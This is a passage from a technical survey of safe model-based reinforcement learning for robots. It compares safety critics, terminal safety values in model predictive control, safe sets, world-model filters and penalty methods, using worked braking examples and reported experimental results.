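The critic can also learn the model's errors. *Soft MPCritic* (2026) trains a terminal Q-function on short model rollouts, and with this Q-function a simulated quadrotor completed laps without extra sampling during flight. When the rollouts came from a single imperfect model, the Q-function learned from biased predictions and performance fell. Using several models reduced this problem.

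Another remedy is to keep plans close to actions that the critic has data about. In LOOP, the critic estimates the value of a learned policy, but the planner chooses the actions. If the planner's actions diverge from the policy's, the data no longer match the policy being evaluated, and the critic's errors build up. Sikchi and colleagues therefore draw the first candidates from a mixture of the policy's actions and the previous plan, and limit the number of search rounds so that the final plan stays close to them. Without this restriction, a simulated two-legged walker learned poorly. Another method instead trains the policy to stay close to the planner's choices. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) builds on it by also changing the critic's training targets and the planner's terminal value. Both papers deal with reward critics, but a safety critic has the same weakness.

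### Ending each plan where the agent has succeeded before

A planner can also require each plan to end somewhere familiar instead of relying on a risk estimate. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2019) uses this approach for repetitive tasks with a fixed start and goal. The agent begins with demonstrations that are slow but break no constraints. It stores the states from which it has gone on to reach the goal, and it accepts a plan only if the plan's last state is close to one of them. The reasoning is that if the agent has finished the task safely from there before, it can probably do so again.

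The planner uses the cross-entropy method with five learned dynamics networks, and simulates each action sequence several times. It discards a sequence if any of its rollouts ends outside the stored region, or if too many of them break a constraint, such as hitting an obstacle. Among the rest, it looks for the sequence that should reach the goal soonest, using a terminal value to estimate the time remaining after the plan ends. A plan may leave the stored region as long as it returns by its final step, H. When such a plan leads to a success, the agent adds the states it visited to the region, so it can improve on its demonstrations.

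In four simulated navigation tasks, SAVED never broke a constraint. Removing the requirement on the last state lowered its success rate considerably, especially where there were obstacles. In a simple reaching task, the requirement made no difference.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also had a da Vinci surgical robot learn to tie a knot faster than in its demonstrations while staying within 1 cm of their path. It succeeded in over 75% of its first 50 attempts, which took about an hour, though it occasionally violated the path constraint. After training, it tied the knot in all 20 trials, averaging 22 steps compared with 34 in the demonstrations. A planner with the same kind of constraint and twice the horizon, but no terminal value or stored region, rarely violated the constraint but almost never tied the knot. A model-free learner violated the constraint on nearly every attempt.

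SAVED compares states by distance, which works for a few joint positions but not for camera images. Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LS3*, short for Latent Space Safe Sets, compress each image into 32 numbers and train a classifier to recognise states from successful episodes. Its training target for a state is

max( 1 if the state is from a successful episode and 0 otherwise, γ_S × classifier's output for the next state )

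A state from a failed episode therefore still gets a high score if it came just before a good state. With γ_S = 0.9, it scores 0.9 if it is one step before a state that scores 1, and 0.81 if it is two steps before. The planner uses a second classifier, which detects states that break a constraint, to check the intermediate steps of a plan.

Wilcox and colleagues ran the planner with and without the requirement to end in the safe set. The figures are averages over ten runs and cover all training episodes.

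| Simulated task | Success with safe set | Success without | Violations with safe set | Violations without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering around an obstacle | 98.8% | 81.8% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 87.0% | 73.6% | 10.2% | 24.7% |
| Pushing three blocks | 64.8% | 36.6% | 10.7% | 12.2% |

The safe set clearly reduced violations in the first two tasks. In the pushing task, it nearly doubled the success rate, but the difference in violations is too small to distinguish from chance. An agent using Recovery RL had a violation rate of only 5.4% in that task and a success rate of 47%. Wilcox and colleagues attribute the low violation rate to the low success rate, since an agent that makes little progress spends less time near the states where violations happen.

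They also varied the planning horizon in the pushing task. With one step, the agent learned quickly but could not improve much, because every plan had to stay close to states it already knew. With a long horizon, the model's errors made the agent unreliable. Three steps worked best, although the bound for reward would favour a longer horizon.

In the same task, the search exploited a critic's errors. Wilcox and colleagues found that raising the minimum score for a plan's last state helped at first because it kept the agent near familiar states. Raising it too far made performance worse because the search settled on local peaks in the classifier's estimate. In normal use, the minimum starts at 0.8 in most tasks, and the planner lowers it by a fifth whenever no candidate passes. This lets the planner keep finding plans, but it relaxes the safety requirement when the agent is in the most difficulty.

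A safe set based on past success is stricter than one based on avoiding failure. A parked car is safe indefinitely, but it would not be in SAVED's safe set unless the agent had once finished its task from near that spot. This suits a robot that repeats one job but would be very restrictive for one that gets a new goal every day.

### SafeDreamer and the choice between planning and imagined training

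*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) applies constrained planning to robots that navigate by camera. It builds on DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a policy inside a learned world model. Two of the three versions tested plan when they act. At each step, they sample 500 sequences of 15 actions, predict the outcomes in the world model, and refine the best sequences over six rounds.

Their safety check does not use the cost critic. Huang and colleagues wanted to avoid the critic's errors, so they take the predicted cost over the 15 steps and scale it up to a whole episode:

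estimated episode cost = (predicted cost over H steps / H) × episode length

With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 2, the predicted cost over 15 steps has to stay below 0.03. A single predicted collision with a cost of 1 scales to 67 over a full episode, so the check rejects any plan in which the model clearly predicts a collision. But it accepts plan A, because the danger comes after the 15-step horizon. If too few plans pass, the planner ignores reward and looks for the plan with the lowest predicted cost.

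The planner uses a cost limit above zero because the learned cost model can assign small positive costs even to completely safe states. With a limit of zero, the planner might reject every plan, and the agent would become too cautious to learn.

The first planning version, OSRP, picks the plan with the highest predicted return among those that pass the check. The second, OSRP-Lag, also uses the cost critic, subtracting λ times the predicted long-term cost from the return. This can change the ranking of plans that pass the check, but it cannot rule any out. The multiplier λ depends on the cost of recent episodes and cannot exceed 0.1, so the critic must predict at least 30 more units of cost to outweigh three extra points of return.

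The third version, BSRP-Lag, trains a policy on imagined 15-step rollouts, with a penalty for long-term cost. It then chooses actions by running the policy directly instead of planning, which is much faster. On five image-based tasks, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method that also trains in imagination, and incurred 94.3% less cost.

Neither approach was better on every task. When the robot had to press buttons among moving obstacles, OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag, perhaps because planning at each step let it respond to the obstacles' current movements. When the robot had to push a box, the best strategy was to wedge its head into a gap in the box. BSRP-Lag learned to do this, but both planning versions had difficulty finding the strategy. Huang and colleagues suggest that a limited number of short plans is not enough to find such a precise skill, whereas training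 in imagination can develop it over many rollouts. In a task with more obstacles, OSRP-Lag was more cautious than OSRP, as expected given its cost critic.

These explanations are plausible but untested, as is Huang and colleagues' explanation of another result. A planner that used the true simulator as its model and had no critics had difficulty with the moving obstacles despite its perfect predictions. They attribute this to the missing cost critic. But this planner sampled only 150 sequences per round because the simulator was slow, so the smaller search may also have contributed.

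*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) combines planning with policy training, using MPC in a learned world model and reinforcement learning under a cost constraint.

### Testing the terminal safety value directly

The clearest test of a terminal safety value is in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). A seven-joint robot arm with weakened motors had to move a heavy load past an obstacle. Like the car approaching the wall, the arm could be on course for a collision that its motors were too weak to prevent.

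The planner used a physics model of the arm and a neural network that computed the safety margin value from the arm's seven joint positions and seven joint speeds. Each plan had to keep the arm clear of the obstacle and end in a state with a value of at least 0.05. The table gives the share of 100 simulated trials without a collision, with planning steps of 0.04 seconds. The last column is for a planner without the requirement on the final state, whose actions then passed through a safety filter that used the same learned value.

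| Horizon | Without terminal safety value | With terminal safety value | Filter after the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 steps | 70% | 81% | 83% |
| 10 steps | 81% | 84% | 88% |
| 12 steps | 83% | 84% | 90% |
| 15 steps | 84% | 88% | 82% |

The terminal value made a large difference when the planner's horizon was only a quarter of a second. With horizons of ten steps or more, its advantage over the plain planner was small enough to be chance over 100 trials, because the plain planner could already predict most collisions. A terminal safety value is therefore most useful when limited computing time forces a short horizon, or when the system needs a long time to stop.

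In simulation, the filter was about as safe as the constrained planner, but including safety in the plan kept the arm up to 2.5 cm further from the obstacle on average and reduced the number of solver iterations. On a real arm with a virtual obstacle, the constrained planner avoided a collision in 8 of 10 trials, the filter in 4 and the plain planner in 3. Ten trials per method are too few to measure these large differences precisely.

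With an exact safety value, a planner that starts in a safe state should never run out of acceptable plans, because it can always drop the first action of its previous plan and add a safe action at the end. With a learned value, the constrained planner failed in 83 of 500 simulated trials. In 72 of these, the learned value for the arm's state was still in the safe range when the solver first failed to meet the terminal constraint, and a collision followed. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues explain that the learned value can change sharply between neighbouring states, which makes it hard to use in a gradient-based solver. A larger margin can make this worse because it leaves fewer acceptable plans.

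### Building safety into the samples

Many planners avoid gradients by using model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which is similar to the cross-entropy method. MPPI samples many action sequences and averages them, giving more weight to those with better scores. To account for safety, designers usually subtract a large penalty from the score of each unsafe sequence.

The penalty does not guarantee that the average of the samples is safe. If half of the good samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average can go straight into it. *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026) proves that the MPPI update solves an unconstrained least-squares problem, and uses a safety value to make up for the lack of constraints.

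*DualGuard MPPI* (2025) uses a safety value while generating samples, so every sampled action sequence is safe. The designer doesn't have to tune a penalty, and the planner doesn't waste samples on unsafe plans. The method depends on an accurate safety value. If a learned critic replaces the exact value, its errors can affect every sample.

### Checking every step instead of the last

Younger's planner applies a safety condition to each step of the plan and leaves the terminal value to reward alone. It works in a world model learned from a fixed dataset. One network predicts the distance to the nearest hazard, and h is this distance minus a buffer. Every step of a plan has to satisfy

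h(next) ≥ 0.95 × h(now)

The robot may use up at most 5% of its remaining distance per step, so it has to slow down as it approaches a hazard. With no buffer, a car at 10 m/s covers 1 m per step and would have to start slowing 20 m from the wall, twice its stopping distance. Unlike a correct safety margin value, the rule doesn't depend on what the brakes can do, so a car with weaker brakes could satisfy it at one step and be unable to satisfy it at the next.

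Younger's method starts from a sampled plan, replaces the nonlinear functions with linear approximations, solves the simpler problem and repeats. In two simulated tasks with a robot moving among hazards, 21% of its episodes ended in a violation, compared with 25% for both MPPI and the cross-entropy method, which had the same safety condition and drew 128 times as many samples. The difference could be due to chance. When the method started from its previous plan instead of a sampled one, the violation rate rose to 58%, so its safety depended heavily on a good starting plan. Each decision took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds with a ten-step horizon, which is too slow for many robots.

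All the planners were safer with longer horizons of 20 and 30 steps. However, Younger trained a separate world model for each horizon, and the models may have differed in quality, so these results do not show how far ahead to plan.

In the task with fewer obstacles, violations fell from 57% with no buffer to 7% with a buffer of 0.5 m, but the return dropped from a peak of 1.9 to 0.6. In the more crowded task, violations fell from 37% to 13% with a buffer of 0.1 or 0.2 m, then rose to 43% at 0.5 m. With the largest buffer, the solver found no acceptable plan nearby on 26% of steps, probably because the buffers left little room between the obstacles.

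With a buffer of at least 0.1 m, a violation followed within the planning horizon on only 0.04% of the steps where the plan met the safety condition, compared with 3% of the steps where it did not. For each planner, at least 93% of violations came after a plan that its own model had classified as unsafe. The search therefore found few falsely safe plans, contrary to the usual worry about optimisers. One likely reason is that the network learned from measured distances, which are easier to predict than a failure many steps away, so the result may not carry over to risk critics.

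In these cases, the planner had a warning but no better action, and it executed the unsafe plan anyway. Younger proposes using the warning to hand control to a fallback controller.

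## How do these methods relate to model-augmented actor-critic learning?

A planner searches again at every step. The same model and critic can instead train a policy in advance, so choosing an action takes one pass through a network. *Model-Augmented Actor-Critic* (Clavera, Fu and Abbeel, 2020) does this by differentiating through a short rollout. It deals only with reward, but the same equations can also include risk.

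### Differentiating a rollout

The policy has parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Training adjusts them to maximise

J(θ) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r(s_{H−1}) + γᴴ Q(s_H, a_H) ]

The rollout starts from a state in the agent's data. The policy chooses every action, the learned model predicts every next state, and the critic's terminal value covers everything after step H. MPC maximises almost the same score, but it optimises the actions from one particular state, while model-augmented actor-critic learning optimises the parameters of a policy that has to act in all states.

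A small change in θ changes the first action and therefore the next predicted state, which changes the next reward and action, and so on up to the critic. The model, policy, reward and critic are all differentiable, so the chain rule gives the gradient of J.

For example, take the earlier car, 12.5 m from a wall at 10 m/s, with a policy that brakes at a constant rate θ, currently zero. The terminal value is the safety margin, which is −2.5 m after five steps of coasting. The model predicts that each extra 1 m/s² of braking leaves the car 0.125 m further from the wall and 0.5 m/s slower. The critic estimates that each 1 m/s of lost speed shortens the stopping distance by 2 m. The gradient is therefore 0.125 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.125 m of margin per m/s². Dividing the 2.5 m shortfall by this gradient gives an estimate, from one rollout, that the car should brake at about 2.2 m/s², close to the exact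 answer of 2.3 m/s².

To differentiate through random actions, the algorithm writes each action as a = μ(s) + σ(s)ε, where μ and σ are the policy's outputs and ε is noise from a fixed bell curve. With ε held constant, the action is an ordinary function of θ and has a derivative. The algorithm treats the model's random next states the same way. A derivative computed like this is called a pathwise derivative. REINFORCE, an older method, instead tries random actions and makes those from high-scoring rollouts more likely. It doesn't need the model's derivatives, but its estimates are noisy and it needs many more samples.

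The method becomes an ordinary model-free actor-critic when the rollout length H is 0, because only the critic is left in the objective, and it learns the policy from the model alone, without a critic, when H is infinite. In long rollouts, the product of many derivatives tends to explode or vanish. Using the critic's value at the end of the rollout allows the rollout to be short, so fewer derivatives are multiplied together.

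### Errors in slopes

A safety filter needs the critic's value to be right. If a critic overestimates every margin by 0.6 m, the car's filter will let it crash, but the critic's gradient is still perfect. Conversely, a critic can be accurate to within a few centimetres and still have the wrong slope. Clavera and colleagues therefore measure errors in derivatives, and prove that

error in the gradient of J ≤ c₁(H) ε_f + c₂(H) ε_Q

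where ε_f is the largest error in the model's derivatives and ε_Q is the error in the critic's.

They then compare two policies after a single update, one with the exact gradient and one with the learned gradient:

return (learned) ≥ return (exact) − constant × ( c₁(H) ε_f + c₂(H) ε_Q )

The constant grows with the step size and the largest reward. The paper calls this monotonic improvement, but it guarantees an improvement only if the gain from the exact update exceeds the error term.

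The bound is too loose to use for choosing H. Its proof gives c₂(H) = (γK)ᴴ, where K, assumed to be above 1, limits how much the effect of a change in θ can grow in one step. With γ = 0.99, the critic's share of the error shrinks with H only if K is below about 1.01. If K is larger, both terms grow with H and the bound is smallest at H = 0, where the model supplies no gradient. Experiments showed the opposite, and Clavera and colleagues tuned H by trial.

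Their first experiment used a simple linear system for which they could calculate the exact gradient. As H increased, the error in the learned gradient first fell, because the model's derivatives were more accurate than the critic's, and then rose as the model's errors accumulated.

They also trained four simulated robots: a hopper, a two-legged walker, a half-cheetah and a four-legged ant. The half-cheetah had a near-optimal policy after just over 50 episodes, while earlier model-based methods needed at least twice as many. The ant took 150 episodes. Setting H to 0 severely reduced performance, even though the critic could still learn from model-generated data. Estimating each gradient from a single rollout worked for the simple robots but not for the ant.

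Finally, they added MPC to the trained policies, with the policy supplying the first candidates for the search.

| Robot | Return of the policy alone | Return with MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,060 ± 1,450 | 3,970 ± 1,480 |
| Half-cheetah | 10,700 ± 253 | 10,900 ± 95 |
| Hopper | 2,770 ± 3 | 2,800 ± 11 |
| Walker | 1,610 ± 404 | 1,760 ± 78 |

On the half-cheetah and the hopper, MPC added 2% or less, so the policies had already learned most of what the search could find. MPC added 30% on the ant, but this gain is smaller than the variation in the ant results.

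### Three uses of a model

These experiments used the model in three different ways, and most methods use only one or two of them.

| Use | What the model provides | When it runs | What chooses the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating data | Predicted transitions for training a critic and a policy | During training | The policy |
| Supplying gradients | The effect of a small change in an action on later states | During training | The policy |
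| Searching | Predicted outcomes of candidate plans | At every decision | The planner |

Generating data places the fewest requirements on the model. The training algorithm treats the predicted transitions like real ones, and could get them from any simulator. The policy still improves by following the critic's gradient at the current state, as it does at H = 0. Using the model's gradients requires a differentiable model whose gradients are accurate. A search like the cross-entropy method needs no gradients, but the model has to run fast enough to choose the robot's actions in real time.

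### Risk in place of reward

A recovery policy can be trained with the same method by minimising the discounted probability of failure:

E[ c(s₀) + γ c(s₁) + … + γᴴ⁻¹ c(s_{H−1}) + γᴴ Q_risk(s_H, a_H) ]

As before, c is 1 at a failure, which ends the rollout, and 0 elsewhere. With H = 0, the policy minimises Q_risk(s, a), just as Recovery RL's model-free recovery policy does. With a larger H, training pushes the policy towards the actions MPC would find by searching for the least risky plan from each state. A policy could also learn to minimise the sum of risks that Recovery RL's planner uses.

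Clavera and colleagues do not discuss safety, and this link to recovery comes from comparing the equations. The comparison suggests that a recovery policy trained with a moderate H could get some of the planner's benefit in block lifting without the computation the planner needs. None of the experiments below tests this, because they train task policies or safety filters.

The learned policy matches MPC only approximately. One network has to serve every state, so it may act less well in a rare emergency than a planner that optimizes actions for that state alone. Gradient steps can also get stuck in a local optimum. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, small changes to a policy that goes left may never reveal that going right is safer.

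One advantage of the policy over MPC is that it reacts to each predicted state within the rollout. In the two-step example from Murphy's book, the policy would correctly value going up at 30 instead of 15.

The failure signal c is a bigger obstacle. It jumps from 0 to 1, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. If a rollout hits the wall on its third step, the sum above is γ³, and braking slightly harder doesn't change it. Rollouts that reach a failure, which are the most dangerous ones, therefore provide no gradient. Rollouts that end before a failure provide one only through the terminal critic, so the policy depends on the critic's slope, as it does at H = 0.

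A graded signal avoids this problem. The car example works because the safety margin value changes smoothly with distance and speed. A neural network that predicts the cost also has a slope, but an accurate one is almost flat away from the edge of a hazard. REINFORCE doesn't need the slope of c, but its estimates are noisier.

### Search now or train beforehand

A trained policy chooses actions much faster than MPC. In *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System*, Peng, Mu and colleagues compared the two on a car-following task. Their policy took 0.051 milliseconds per action, and MPC took 8.168, about 160 times as long. Thomas and colleagues also argue that MPC may be too slow to control robots in real time. However, training a policy can take days. A single run of Thomas and colleagues' method took up to 72 hours on one graphics processor.

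MPC adapts to model changes more easily than a trained policy does. If a car's brakes get weaker, the planner can use the corrected model at its next decision, while the policy has to be retrained. But a planner that uses a critic to estimate value beyond the end of its rollouts adapts only partly, because the critic was trained with the old brakes.

Suppose the car's maximum braking falls from 5 to 4 m/s². At 10 m/s it now needs 12.5 m to stop, so it has to brake immediately if the wall is 12.5 m away. A planner with the corrected model and the old critic evaluates a plan to coast for one step and brake for four. It correctly predicts that the car will then be 7.8 m from the wall at 8.4 m/s. The old critic estimates the stopping distance from that speed as 7.1 m, so the planner accepts the plan. The true stopping distance is 8.8 m, so once the car has coasted for the first step of 0.1 s,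 it can no longer avoid the wall.

### Following a car with a known model

Peng and colleagues' policy controls a car that should drive fast and stay close behind another car, whose position varies randomly. The gap has to stay above 2 m for 80 steps (8 seconds) with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm has an accurate model of both cars, including the noise.

Instead of limiting the expected number of failing steps, which can be far too strict, Peng and colleagues estimate the probability directly. They simulate 8,192 rollouts and count the fraction p that stay safe. If p is high enough, the policy follows the gradient of the reward alone. Otherwise it follows

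gradient of reward − b (1 − δ − p) × gradient of expected failing steps

The weight b grows during training, so violations become more and more expensive. The probability p has no usable gradient of its own, which is why the expected number of failing steps stands in for it. That number comes from a yes-or-no signal, so they replace the signal with a smooth curve:

cost = 1 / (1 + e^(−10h)), where h = 2 m − gap

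The curve has a slope of 2.5 per metre at the minimum gap, but only 0.0005 one metre above it. A policy therefore learns about danger only from rollouts that come very close to the minimum gap. If the 10 in the formula were 1, the curve would still slope noticeably at larger gaps, but a safe gap of 3 m would have a cost of 0.27 at every step.

With a required safety probability of 90%, the results were:

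| Method | Safe rollouts | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' method | 90.3% | 50.2 |
| Model-free, limiting expected failures | 99.7% | 31.8 |
| MPC | 99.4% | 43.5 |
| Filter on an unconstrained policy | 91.8% | 42.7 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 20 | 100% | 43.1 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 0.2% | 196.1 |

Their method came closest to the required probability and earned the most reward of the methods that met it. It also needed about a fifth as many training iterations as the model-free method. The last two rows show that a fixed penalty is hard to choose, since halving its weight turned a perfectly safe policy into one that nearly always failed. With a required probability of 99.9%, their method reached 99.88% and earned only slightly more reward than MPC, because there was little unnecessary caution left to remove.

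Like safeLOOP, the method has a terminal value for reward but none for safety. Omitting the safety value matters little here, because an eight-second rollout is long for a car following another at moderate speed. A shorter rollout would need a safety critic at the end.

### Reward and cost through a learned world model

The published method closest to Clavera and colleagues' objective with a cost added is LAMBDA, which As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, designed for robots that see through a camera. It learns a world model, trains one critic for reward and one for cost on imagined rollouts, and differentiates both predictions through the model to update the policy. If J_c is the predicted cost and d the limit, the policy's loss includes the penalty

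λ (J_c − d) + (μ/2) (J_c − d)²

This is an augmented Lagrangian. It adjusts λ much as an ordinary Lagrangian method does, but the squared term penalizes a large violation immediately, before λ has grown. When the cost is so far below the limit that λ would become negative, the penalty becomes constant and doesn't affect the policy.

Like a planner, a policy trained this way can exploit the model's errors. As and colleagues therefore draw several versions of the world model that are plausible given the data, simulate the policy in each, and take the highest predicted reward and the highest predicted cost. Suppose five versions predict costs of 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30, and the limit is 25. The average, 17.4, is within the limit, but LAMBDA uses 30 and makes the policy more cautious. Using the highest predicted reward encourages the robot to explore. A version of LAMBDA that averaged over the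 models instead found policies that earned less reward and were less safe.

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six tasks in which a robot had to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without touching hazards. LAMBDA was the only method that kept its average cost within the limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode on all six tasks. It trained for one or two million steps per task, while the model-free methods trained for 10 million, or 100 million with the four-legged robot. LAMBDA never learned to push the box to its goal, which they attribute to how little the camera can see in that task.

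LAMBDA incurred about the same safety cost during training as the model-free methods. Its policy is safe only at the end of training, and only in the sense that its average cost stays within a limit. As and colleagues leave open how to satisfy the constraint throughout learning.

The LAMBDA paper also tested a planner that searched in the same world model in place of the policy, and it did considerably worse. The paper attributes this to the planner having no critics, so that it ignored everything after its short horizon. The experiment therefore shows the value of a terminal critic as much as that of training a policy, and a planner with LAMBDA's critics would have been a fairer comparison. In SafeDreamer's comparison of planning with a trained policy, neither was better on every task.

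A camera often misses hazards that are recorded in a simulator's state. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this extra information during training. The policy receives only images, but the reward and cost critics also receive the simulator's true state. A second world model predicts how this state changes, and it runs in parallel with the image-based model to generate imagined 15-step rollouts. After training, the robot needs only the image-based model and the policy.

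Huang and colleagues offer a proof that critics without access to the true state underestimate future cost. But the proof defines long-term cost with the same equation as reward, so it assumes the agent picks the action with the highest long-term cost. For an agent that tries to keep cost low, the inequality is reversed. Suppose a hazard is equally likely to be on the left or the right. An agent that can see it has a risk of zero, while one that can't has a risk of one half, so a critic that assumed the agent could see would underestimate the risk. The critics in the actual algorithm don't have this problem, because they estimate the cost of the current policy, which acts on images.

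On five simulated navigation and pushing tasks, the method earned more reward than SafeDreamer, with almost no safety cost. On a second set of tasks, its training took 28% longer. LAMBDA earned similar rewards but exceeded the safety cost limit. The better-informed critics contributed little by themselves. Most of the improvement came from training the image-based model to infer the hidden information, which changes the information available to the policy.

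PIGDreamer may not train its policy by passing gradients through the learned model, as Clavera and colleagues do. Its published loss stops gradients from passing through the predicted rewards. Taken literally, this would leave the rewards with no influence on the policy, so the formula must leave something out. It is therefore unclear from the formula whether the policy is trained with the model's gradients or only with its rollouts.

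### A penalty large enough to rule out failure

Thomas and colleagues' method, SMBPO (Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization), uses its model only to generate data. A single critic learns the combined value of reward and failure, without a separate safety critic. Failure is a permanent state that gives a reward of −C at every step.

Thomas and colleagues calculate how large C has to be so that no reward can outweigh it. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic and that every doomed state leads to a failure within H* steps. An unsafe action can then earn the largest reward, r_max, for at most H* steps before the penalty starts. A safe action earns at least the smallest reward, r_min, forever. The safe action has the higher value whenever

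C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

For a car with H* = 20, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.99, any C above 0.22 is enough. This threshold is small because the penalty continues forever after a failure. With γ = 0.8, C has to be above 86, because discounting removes almost all of the penalty for a failure 20 steps away.

This result holds only if the values are exact. To allow for an imperfect model, Thomas and colleagues have the model predict a set of possible next states, and assume that the set always contains the true one. The critic uses the worst state in the set, so it never overestimates the true value. If some action still has a value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest value is certain to be safe. Where the model's predictions are uncertain, the sets are large, the values fall, and there may be no such action.

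The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested departs from this theory. It averages the predictions of several networks instead of using the worst one, because using the worst made the agent too cautious to explore. Nothing ensures that the networks' predictions include the true next state, and nobody knows H* for a walking robot. They used rollouts of 10 steps, which worked slightly better than 5.

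Their appendix sketches an extension to random dynamics, but it doesn't work as written. In this extension, an action is unsafe if its chance of eventual failure is at least p, and every unsafe action has a probability of at least q of failing within H steps. The formula for C requires qγᴴ to be larger than p, which is impossible because q cannot exceed p, as stated in the appendix. The formula fails because a finite penalty can't separate an action whose chance of failure is just below p from one whose chance is just above it.

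In experiments with a hopper, an ant, a humanoid and a half-cheetah that must not land on its head, SMBPO earned returns similar to or better than those of several model-free safe methods, with far fewer failures. The same algorithm failed more often with C = 0, so the model alone did not account for the reduction in failures. Raising C reduced failures further but slowed learning.

The settings used for Recovery RL, one of the model-free methods, may have put it at a disadvantage. Thomas and colleagues tuned its discount factor between 0.5 and 0.7 and its risk limit between 0.2 and 0.4. With the values they chose, the critic's risk estimate exceeds the limit at most one step before an unavoidable failure for the humanoid, two for the hopper and the half-cheetah, and three for the ant. No combination in these ranges gives more than four steps. A robot that is already falling can do little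 in that time, while SMBPO's rollouts covered ten steps. Thomas and colleagues also left out Recovery RL's planning version, which would have been the closer comparison because SMBPO uses a model.

### Learning a filter inside the model

SMBPO still learns about many failures by having them. Dyna-SAuR, the method that Eisele and colleagues developed to avoid failures during training, moves that practice into the model. It repeats three stages:

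1. Train seven neural networks to predict the next state, using all the real data so far.
2. Train a safety filter entirely in model rollouts.
3. Train the task policy in the model and in the real environment, with the filter correcting its actions, and collect new data.

The networks' predictions agree where they have plenty of data and diverge elsewhere. If the predictions for a state-action pair differ by more than a threshold, the algorithm treats that pair as a failure. The filter therefore learns to avoid both real failures and regions where the model can't be trusted to predict them. As new data arrive, the trusted region grows and the next filter can allow more actions.

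For the filter, every step in the safe and trusted region earns 1. Leaving it costs 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 with the discount factor of 0.99 that Eisele and colleagues used, and ends the rollout. The filter's critic is thus a safety critic with values between −100 and 100. They prove that a value Q also gives a minimum for the expected time to failure:

expected steps ≥ log_γ( (1 − (1 − γ) Q) / 2 )

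A value of −100 gives 0 steps, and a value of 0 gives 69.

The filter draws a line through the space of possible actions, allows everything on one side, and moves a forbidden proposed action to the nearest allowed one. For a car whose action ranges from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration), the filter outputs a single number u. The sign of u determines which end of the range is safe, and its size determines how much of the range is forbidden. With u = −0.7, the car has to brake with at least 40% of its full force, so a proposal to accelerate becomes −0.4. A small penalty on the size of u discourages needless restrictions. In Eisele and colleagues' tests, encoding the line's direction and position in one number mattered most. The filter never became reliable when it had to learn them as separate numbers.

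For the walking robot, 45% of the filter's rollouts started shortly before an earlier failure, and another 45% started in situations where the task policy earned high reward, since an overcautious filter would do the most harm there. Failures increased without this selection.

The hundredfold reduction in training failures mentioned earlier comes from ten runs of every method on each task. The cart had to travel to a point near the end of its track while balancing its pole, and the two-legged robot had to walk without leaning or jumping too far. With the cart, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run and earned the highest return of the safe methods. With the walker, it earned about as much as a standard Lagrangian method.

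A similar model-based learner without a filter achieved higher returns on both tasks, so Dyna-SAuR gave up some return for safety. Its return on the walker also stopped improving early, and Eisele and colleagues suspect that the trusted region grows too slowly when there are many dimensions. Dyna-SAuR also retrains the filter from scratch in every round, which takes about 40 minutes each time for the cart and about seven hours for the walker.

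The failure count excludes the initial data collection. Dyna-SAuR needed 30,000 steps of initial data for the cart and 4 million for the walker, as much as it would later collect in 100 rounds of safe training. These steps came from controllers that could already keep their balance, run with added noise, a random action in place of every second one, and no safety constraint. The comparison is still fair because the other methods had the same amount of experience before the count began, but the hundredfold reduction in failures doesn't apply to a robot that starts with no experience.

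The initial data could instead come from the logs of a machine already in use. Those logs would need to include the outcomes of many different actions in similar states, but they rarely do if the controller is competent, because it tends to take the same action each time.

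## Can a safety value learned inside a world model be trusted?

Dyna-SAuR learned its filter in a model of quantities that sensors can measure, such as a cart's position and speed. Many household failures involve quantities that no sensor measures. When a robot lifts an open bag of sweets, nobody knows exactly where the sweets are in the bag, and there is no formula for the distance to a spill. But a camera shows when sweets are on the table, and a person can label those images as failures. A latent safety filter uses such labels to train a safety critic inside a world model. The critic trains on the world model's rollouts and later evaluates its predictions, so a mistake in the model can affect both.

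### A filter that learns from images

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build such a filter in four steps:

1. Train a world model on recorded images and actions. Its encoder turns each image into a latent state z, and its transition model predicts the next latent state from z and an action.
2. Train a classifier ℓ(z) on labelled images, so that its output is positive for safe images and negative for failures.
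3. Train a safety critic and a recovery policy in imagined rollouts, using the discounted safety margin equation with ℓ(z) as the margin.
4. On the robot, predict the latent state that the proposed action leads to, and switch to the recovery policy unless that state's safety value is above a threshold.

The critic and the recovery policy learn by trial and error in the world model, so they don't need demonstrations of recovery. But the recordings must include failures, because the filter can only prevent outcomes that the world model can predict.

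Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that drives at a fixed speed and steers around a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. They trained the world model on 2,000 random drives seen from above, and stopped each imagined rollout after 25 steps to limit its drift from the data. The resulting critic wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. For a critic trained on the car's exact position and heading, these error rates were 1.1% and 0.8%. With this much data, the image-based recovery policy did almost as well as the one with exact information, avoiding the obstacle from 240 of 250 difficult but safe starting states, compared with 246.

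With all right turns removed from the data, the new critic classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. A world model trained without data on ways to escape therefore makes the filter too cautious.

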